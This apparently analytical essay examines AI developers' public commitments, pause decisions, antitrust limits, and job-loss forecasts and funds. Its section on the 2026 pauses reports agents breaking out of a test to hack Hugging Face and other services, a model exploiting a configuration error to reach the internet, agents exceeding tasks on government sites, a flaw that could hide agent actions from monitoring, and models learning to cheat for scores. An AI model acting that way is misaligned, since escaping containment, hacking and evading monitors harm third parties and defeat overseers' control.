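OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it published the explanation alongside the model that needed it, so outsiders could not tell whether it was clarifying the rule or loosening it. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. The same principle would suit safety frameworks, since companies write their own. OpenAI could answer that a state should not penalise a company for breaking a rule it had no fair chance to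 understand, though this argument is weaker when the company wrote the rule.

The Midas Project could publicise its complaint, but only California's attorney general could sue over it. If companies can escape the law by pointing to ambiguities in their own frameworks, they have a reason to write vague ones. An attorney general could discourage this by asking developers to clarify vague terms before a model reaches the relevant threshold.

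### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seemed to test the company's most important promise. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and Musk gave it about $44 million. He claimed that its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning it into a profit-seeking company. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that his lawyer said they "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and had sued only after founding a competitor.

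In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI, finding that he had sued too late. The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge agreed with them and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

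The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its founding promise, or whether a court could enforce such a promise for the public. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls a ruling on a time limit "a statement about timing, not purpose". Even a victory for Musk would have been of limited use to anyone else, because he sued as a donor with a claim over his own gifts, and most people who hear a company's promises have not donated to it.

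The case shows how badly time limits on lawsuits fit promises about the distant future. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had waited too long. The period generally starts when people know, or should know, that something has gone wrong. That date is hard to identify when a company drifts from its promise over a decade. A promise with quarterly figures would make the date of the first breach much clearer, which would help the company as well as its critics.

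State attorneys general can act for the public when a charity abandons its purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions with OpenAI before it restructured in October 2025, so they can now hold it to some of its commitments about safety and control.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on how they would police themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally" binding, The Pulse of NH reported. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

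The promise of an external auditor is the easiest of these to check. Companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by Formosa Deportiva, and anyone can ask Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI to name theirs. But "partner" could describe either METR's desk at Anthropic or a two-week contract to read some documents, and it is unclear whether "independent" excludes a firm that also sells the company's products. OpenAI says its four assessors fulfil its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible, though he believed the same arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge, which suggests that the Accord requires less than the pledge.

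Outsiders can also check whether a board committee exists, particularly at publicly traded companies, which usually disclose their committees, but they can't easily check whether it ever overrules an executive. Internal controls are even harder to check, because only someone with inside access can see whether staff follow them. An evaluator with METR's access could check them, much more easily if each company first published a list of the controls it claims to have.

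Trump did not make the Accord legally enforceable, but companies could unintentionally make it so by advertising their compliance. If a developer told customers in its advertising that it complied with the Accord when it had no auditor, the FTC could treat that claim as deceptive, just as it could a false promise about privacy.

Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, within about six months of making each public commitment, what they have done about it and what they changed as a result. For the Accord, that would mean reporting by the end of March 2027. A useful report would disclose who the company's auditor is, who pays for the audit, what the auditor may see, and whether the company can block publication.

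## Can a developer slow down on the strength of its own forecast?

Even a developer that keeps all its promises may find it expensive to act on a frightening forecast. If it slows down before anything has gone wrong, it bears the cost whether or not the forecast was right, and its rivals may overtake it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says that none could be confident that the others would follow.

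### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose to race or slow down. Together they will earn $100 billion, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other $20 billion. A disaster would cost each of them $100 billion, whichever of them caused it. The chance of a disaster is 30% if both race, 20% if only one does and 5% if neither does.

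If both race, each expects to earn $50 billion and lose $30 billion (30% of $100 billion), which leaves $20 billion. The same calculation gives the other results, in billions of dollars:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A and B each make more money by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with $20 billion each. They could have had $45 billion each if both had slowed down. If A slows down alone, it gives up $30 billion. To make up for that, its decision would have to cut the chance of disaster by more than 30 percentage points, which is impossible when the chance is only 30%.

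A promise to slow down together would not help by itself, because either company could gain $15 billion by making the promise and then racing in secret. Verification can change that. Suppose that A goes back to racing if it catches B cheating early enough, so that B ends up with $20 billion instead of $60 billion. If *d* is the probability that A catches B in time, B can expect to make this much by cheating:

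60 − 40*d*

If *d* is above 37.5%, that is less than the $45 billion B would get by keeping its word. Inspections could therefore miss more than half of all cheating and still deter both companies from it, without any fines. But each company must first expect the other to join. If A thinks B will race from the start, A still does best by racing.

This example counts only the effects on the two companies. Suppose a disaster would also cost the public $1 trillion. If A slows down alone, the chance of disaster falls from 30% to 20%, which saves the public an expected $100 billion and costs A only $20 billion. Slowing down alone can therefore benefit the world even when it hurts the company. To show that slowing down alone would be pointless, A would have to argue that the danger would hardly fall because B would build the same system anyway.

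The two companies may also disagree about the danger. If B thinks there is no chance of disaster, it expects $50 billion whether both race or both slow down, so it gains nothing from an agreement. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has to persuade them that its forecast is right, which is another reason to publish the evidence.

Real companies can also slow down in steps rather than choose once between racing and stopping. They can hold back one model or delay one training run, then see what their rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

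### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

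OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

Besides the hack, OpenAI's other reason was early evidence that its unfinished model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described its measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improved. So OpenAI was partly looking ahead, but its evidence came from a model it already had.

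In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause started about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dated the incident to 2 September. If both dates are right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before it paused. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also connected the pause with reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites.

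OpenAI used the 11 days to test its defences by having teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and when training resumed in October it barred its frontier models from the internet during training. This restriction may matter more than the pause because it remains in place. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

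Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The pause on releases will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

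| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Mythos's hacking ability in tests | General release of Mythos-class models | About four months | Anthropic released one in June |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face hack | Use of frontier models where they could execute code or might reach the internet | Varied | Work resumed case by case |
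| OpenAI, announced in August | The hack, and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Training resumed, but some work on Astra waited for better security |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
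| Anthropic, November | Precaution, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic, November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Still in force on 30 November |

The delay to pretraining comes closest of these to a pause based on a forecast, although incidents had influenced Anthropic's thinking. In September, Amodei cited the Hugging Face hack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

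A new rule at Anthropic is more clearly based on a prediction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its own successor without human help but may be able to in the near future, so the rule guards against an ability that no model has shown. The rule also restricts Anthropic fairly little. The company can use the new model for safety work straight away, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

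### Limits on speed and limits on ability

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a letter of that name, which he linked to in his September essay. In *America First*, mtslive credits the letter with drawing attention to the idea of slowing AI so that alignment research, and perhaps the economy, can catch up.

In his essay, Amodei explained why he had not supported this earlier. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared doing so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

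Amodei still opposes a full pause. In his second essay, he called it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would miss its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei explained neither why he believes safe development is possible nor how he would find out that he was wrong. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic's promise to stop depends on its own change of mind, with no threshold or test that anyone else could apply.

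Amodei's proposed waiting period would lengthen the development cycle by a larger proportion as AI research sped up. Suppose researchers working with a new model need 120 days to build the next one. If they make no progress during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12% and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 75%. If AI later cut the work to 14 days, the 14-day wait would double the cycle and the 90-day wait would make it more than seven times as long. In practice, researchers could keep using older models during the wait, so it would slow them less than this.

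On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI becomes instead of how fast it improves. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. At the first proposed threshold, the test would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to define the thresholds.

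A limit on model ability could stop developers just short of a dangerous model, while a waiting period would only delay them. But regulators could enforce a waiting period without agreeing on how to measure intelligence. They would instead need to know when training had finished, which models counted as advancing the frontier and what the developer was using them for.

Christiano wants developers to slow down sooner. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. None of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. He thinks the Hugging Face hack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control. He thinks most of the danger is more than a year away but sees a meaningful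 risk even in the next six to 12 months.

Christiano argues that the industry probably needs to slow down now to build the security and governance that would let it slow sharply later. He is responding to the objection that developers should save their limited time for later, when models will be more dangerous and more informative to study. He sits on the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI, so he can press for this inside the company.

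According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's first essay. But not all of their companies have slowed down. Freedom Bunker reported that Google, where Hassabis leads AI research, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Zuckerberg disagreed with the proposal itself, saying laboratories could police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. He is right that Meta does not need a rival's consent to delay a model. But in the two-developer example, each company is already free to slow down and chooses not to, so freedom alone does not solve the problem.

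President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If the winner took the whole $100 billion in the example, slowing down alone would cost a developer more. But Trump's argument leaves out the chance that the race ends in a disaster that harms the winner too. According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that Amodei should not lead Anthropic if he sincerely thinks the technology might wipe out humanity.

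### Does a cautious developer do more good by staying at the frontier?

Anthropic's answer to Sacks predates his criticism. In a statement reproduced by Lawfare, the company called its work "a calculated bet". It said that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the lead to others.

Amodei described how a "race to the top" is supposed to work. When a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

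The two-developer example shows how much influence this would take. If A slows down first and B follows, A gets $45 billion, and if B doesn't follow, A gets nothing. If A races, B races too and A gets $20 billion. A should therefore slow down first if it thinks B is more than about 44% likely to follow (20 divided by 45). B could make more money by racing, so it would follow only under pressure from its staff, customers or government.

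There is some evidence that Anthropic's example influences its rivals. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI on the same day that Amodei promised to let them into Anthropic. But Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the company might have made a similar promise after the Hugging Face hack without Anthropic's example. Better evidence would be a practice that rivals adopted only after Anthropic did and kept when it became expensive.

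Even if a leading company improves safety at its rivals, that doesn't settle whether it should slow down, because its lead can also make them hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He argues that the race to the top works best from the lead but also works to some extent from behind. If so, Anthropic could stay a few months back and keep some of its influence. thezvi complains that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, which is a bad trade for anyone who thinks those practices are inadequate.

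The bet would also look better if Anthropic gave up part of its lead when its forecasts warranted it. Amodei has said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June, and he called the six-week delay in November "very substantial". In June, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, recalled that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had thought it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued. Kaplan's objection applies only partly to the company's own delay, because better protection against theft makes a model safer even if no rival does the same.

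Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives several reasons to suspect Anthropic of self-interest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. Its warnings this year have repeatedly coincided with product launches or fundraising. A small laboratory would find Amodei's proposed testing and waiting periods much harder to afford than Anthropic would. The company's shares rose by about 7% on the morning he announced the delay, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

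A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress is more troubling. It leaked in October, six weeks before Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. After the leak, one of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would revise the language on state laws. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have privately asked for weaker rules than it was willing to support in public.

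Anthropic may sincerely believe that the world is safer with it in the lead, but it has hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in that conclusion, so it should not be the only judge of whether the conclusion is true. It could state in advance what evidence would show that its lead was not making the world safer, and ask outside evaluators to look for that evidence.

### Competition law

Developers that agreed to slow down together might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause looks very much like one of these.

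Felstead explains that the risk depends on how the developers design the pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement, so the pauses of 2026 raise little concern. A formal contract to stop together is the riskiest option. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test its models and order pauses. That would be easier to defend, but if one company's failed test forced another to stop, a court might still treat the arrangement as a joint limit on output.

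Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. A court might be more sympathetic about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a developer would first have to risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

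Inspections and penalties for cheating make an agreement stronger, but they also make it easier to prove in court that the agreement exists. Companies could avoid this problem if Congress ordered them to pause, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Amodei's compulsory waiting period would have this advantage. His earlier plan for companies to coordinate among themselves would require a US government exemption from competition law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

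Felstead is right that any exemption should be narrow. Companies legally allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily start protecting their profits in the name of safety.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

In June Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic decided all three itself for its own delay in November. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date for pretraining or would see when it began. In October the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, which offers some support for the company's account because a false statement there could have led to lawsuits. A rival deciding whether to slow down as well would want stronger proof.

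Verification must also be quick, because in the two-developer example it deters cheating only if the other company finds out early enough to respond. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. If it had been part of a joint six-week pause, it could have been training for more than half of that time before anyone else knew.

The companies would also have to agree on what counts as stopping. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and a company could use such runs to improve its methods and catch up quickly when the pause ended. Anthropic's 14-day rule has a similar problem, because research on making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research. Evaluators who already work inside a company could also confirm its planned dates in advance and check its records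 of what each new model was used for.

OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It could at least reduce its rivals' uncertainty by letting its own evaluators announce the start and end of any pause within a day.

### Developers in other countries

Even if American companies solved all these problems among themselves, they would still have China to worry about. Amodei estimates that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the United States could delay its own progress by at most six to 12 months before they caught up, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two.

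That calculation may be too pessimistic. If Chinese developers make progress partly by copying American models, slowing the American frontier would slow them too. mtslive raises the possibility that the United States could control the pace of AI on its own, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model. But one Chinese model released in November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark index, although a company can match a rival's test scores without matching its unreleased models.

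Amodei would try to protect the American lead. The Indian Express reported that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, stronger security against theft, and measures to stop companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. These policies would make it safer for the United States to slow down but also make China less likely to agree to do the same. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

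Amodei thought an international speed limit on self-improving AI was barely possible, and compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Each side could check much of the other's compliance with SALT by photographing missile silos from satellites. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers, so inspectors would need access to the sites or to records from the chips. The United States and China have so far agreed on a much smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other.

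## What do developers owe people whose work they expect AI to replace?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026 to prevent hacking and loss of control, not job losses. Safety measures would do little to protect jobs, because a model can put people out of work by doing what it was designed to do. Yet some of developers' boldest forecasts are about jobs, and the people affected may need years to prepare.

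### Forecasts of job losses

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields including technology, finance, law and consulting, and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said that companies like his had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

The forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Amodei gave no probability, and it is unclear whether he meant half the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would otherwise exist in 2030. The forecast also became firmer as others repeated it. A month later, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Amodei had predicted AI "would" eliminate the jobs, not that it could.

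The forecast's upper unemployment figure, 20%, implies that many experienced workers would lose their jobs as well as entry-level office workers. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. Even if nobody who lost a job found other work, losing half of all entry-level office jobs would raise unemployment to 10% only if those jobs had employed almost 12% of the labour force, and to 20% only if they had employed almost a third.

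*Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how Amodei has since changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass. In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

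Whether the May version is good news for workers depends on demand. Suppose AI takes over 90% of an accountant's work, so each accountant can serve ten times as many clients. If lower prices attract ten times as many clients, every accountant keeps a job. If they attract only five times as many, half the accountants are out of work, which is as bad as the original warning.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave a shorter period. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other people who work at computers within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends between February and August 2027. But his forecast is about tasks, and automating most of a job's tasks need not eliminate the job, as the accountants show.

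Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, and that he did not expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. He and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei's forecast covers almost three more years. But a worker who read only McCrory's forecast would get a very different idea of what Anthropic expects than one who read only Amodei's. The company could publish a single forecast with a probability for each year and explain any disagreement among its staff.

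### Are young workers already losing out?

The best-known evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divides them into five groups.

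Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups (1 − 0.89/1.10). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

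This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with their work. Both patterns fit Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown AI is the cause.

They tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. They then adjusted for other differences between the occupations:

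| Adjustment | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be zero. However, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect if AI is hurting graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Graduates may instead be struggling for some reason unrelated to AI.

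In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work instead. Junior employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, so employers may be less willing to hire them when everyone works from home. The same occupations tend to be exposed to both AI and remote work, so their effects are easy to confuse.

Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared how hiring changed in occupations more and less exposed to AI and to remote work. When they considered each exposure separately, a large increase in either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

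The timing partly supports the remote-work explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, most of the gap they had found remained. Brynjolfsson's team counted employed young people in the United States until June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries and stopped in 2025. AI's role could have grown in the meantime, and remote work cannot easily explain why the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks.

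Evidence on recent graduates is consistent with Lambert and Schindler's. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Temple University (2026) reported that its economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations.

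NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) described a Ramp and Revelio Labs study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which the heaviest investors in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. This does not show that AI creates junior jobs, since fast-growing companies may buy more AI and hire more people at the same time. These companies could also be taking business from competitors that then hire fewer people.

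### What the evidence can show before 2030

These studies can't refute a forecast that runs until May 2030, but they can show how much faster employment would have to fall for it to come true. Employment of young people in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% in 43 months. At that rate, it would be about 22% below its 2022 level by May 2030. To reach half its 2022 level by then, it would have to fall about four and a half times as fast from June 2026. The comparison is rough because these occupations are not identical to the entry-level office jobs Amodei meant.

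Amodei could reply that he expects AI to improve rapidly, so past rates are a poor guide. This is reasonable, but it means his forecast rests mostly on predictions about AI rather than evidence about jobs. He should therefore say what he expects to see along the way. For example, if he predicted that junior employment in exposed occupations would be 25% below its 2022 level by the end of 2027, economists could check this two and a half years before his forecast period ends.

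Unemployment figures will also miss some of the damage because they count only people who are looking for work. They exclude a graduate who gives up the search and returns to university, as well as someone who takes a worse job than she trained for.

A mistaken warning about jobs can also do harm. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and a medical student who took his advice would have given up a good career. Developers should therefore publish evidence against their forecasts as quickly as evidence for them. Anthropic deserves some credit because McCrory published findings that weakened his chief executive's case.

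### Research, data and a public benefit fund

Anthropic's most useful contribution so far may be its data. The Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025, shows which occupations' tasks people use Claude for, and whether they are automating the work or getting help with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this distinction to show where the declines were concentrated. The index covers only one company's products and relies on Claude to classify how people use them, but no outsider could have collected the same information. Similar data from OpenAI and Google would show whether Claude's users were typical.

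Anthropic has promised money as well. In June 2025 it planned to award 20 to 50 research grants of up to $50,000 each, or $2.5 million at most, according to Albergotti. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's prospectus describes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying economic change and its effects on society.

A budget of $200 million is large for research but small for helping the unemployed. If AI put one million Americans out of work, it would come to $200 each. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $200 million every two days or so. Anthropic will also spend about $200 million every two days on computing capacity rented from SpaceX once all of that capacity is available. However, it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, so it had no profits to share.

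In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which might give money to non-profits or directly to particular groups of people. The company explained that "bolder approaches may be needed" to address the effects on jobs (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*). At the offering price in November, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $55 billion, or 275 times the earlier commitment.

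The fund may do less for workers than that figure suggests. It will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will control the shares until the fund sells them or gives them away. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that the plan needed stockholders' approval, and that Anthropic had not disclosed who would be eligible or when it would distribute the money. Anthropic also did not reserve any of the fund for people who lose their jobs.

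Anthropic's board may also choose to add 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that the company had yet to disclose the baseline. It is also unclear how the 50% steps are counted. If Anthropic's value tripled, the board could add 8% of the shares if each step is 50% of the baseline, because the company would have completed four steps, but only 4% if each step is 50% above the last, because it would have completed two.

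All these sums are pledges, which don't help anyone until they are paid. Anthropic could report each year how much it has paid, to whom, and how much went to people who lost work. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already consider the people it affects, who will include millions of workers if its forecasts are right.

OpenAI's plans are also mostly about the future. In 2025 it said it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and build a service to match workers with employers. When it restructured that October, its non-profit foundation received a stake of about 26% and promised $25 billion for work on health and on resilience to AI's risks, neither of which is specifically for displaced workers. Altman had proposed more direct help in a 2021 essay, which called for the government to tax land and to tax large companies 2.5% of their value each year, payable in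 shares, and distribute the proceeds to every adult.

Altman also helped fund a study by the non-profit OpenResearch that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, about $36 million in all. Recipients worked slightly less than a comparison group. The study, which ended in 2023, is useful evidence about cash payments, but its participants had not lost careers to AI.

Amodei also told Axios that the government might take perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earns each time someone uses its models, and redistribute it. On Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, this "token tax" would have raised up to $489 million, more than twice the $200 million commitment. Anthropic could start paying that share voluntarily, although it would bear a cost that its competitors did not. A promise to do so would be much easier to check than a fund with no timetable.

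### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, Oxford researchers O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance, through a binding agreement, to donate part of any extraordinary profits. OpenAI helped fund the work. A company would owe nothing until its annual pre-tax profit exceeded 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Above that threshold, it would owe a higher percentage of each additional band of profit, as with income tax.

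Suppose the world produces $120 trillion in a year and a developer makes a profit of $3 trillion, or 2.5% of the total. It would owe:

| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Share owed | Developer's profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
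| **Total** | | **$3,000 billion** | **$370.8 billion** |

The developer would give away about 12% of its profit. That would provide $37,000 each for 10 million displaced workers but only about $45 for every person in the world, so it matters who is entitled to the money. O'Keefe and colleagues did not decide who should receive it. The Future of Life Institute has since worked on a "Windfall Trust", a fund in which everyone on Earth would have a share.

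A windfall clause is cheapest to sign when success looks unlikely. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Signing would cost the company about $649 million in present value, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. They argued that at this low cost, directors could sign without betraying their shareholders. At a 10% chance, the cost would be ten times as high. A developer that keeps telling investors it will transform the economy may therefore find the clause harder to justify the longer it waits, though a public benefit corporation has more freedom to sign.

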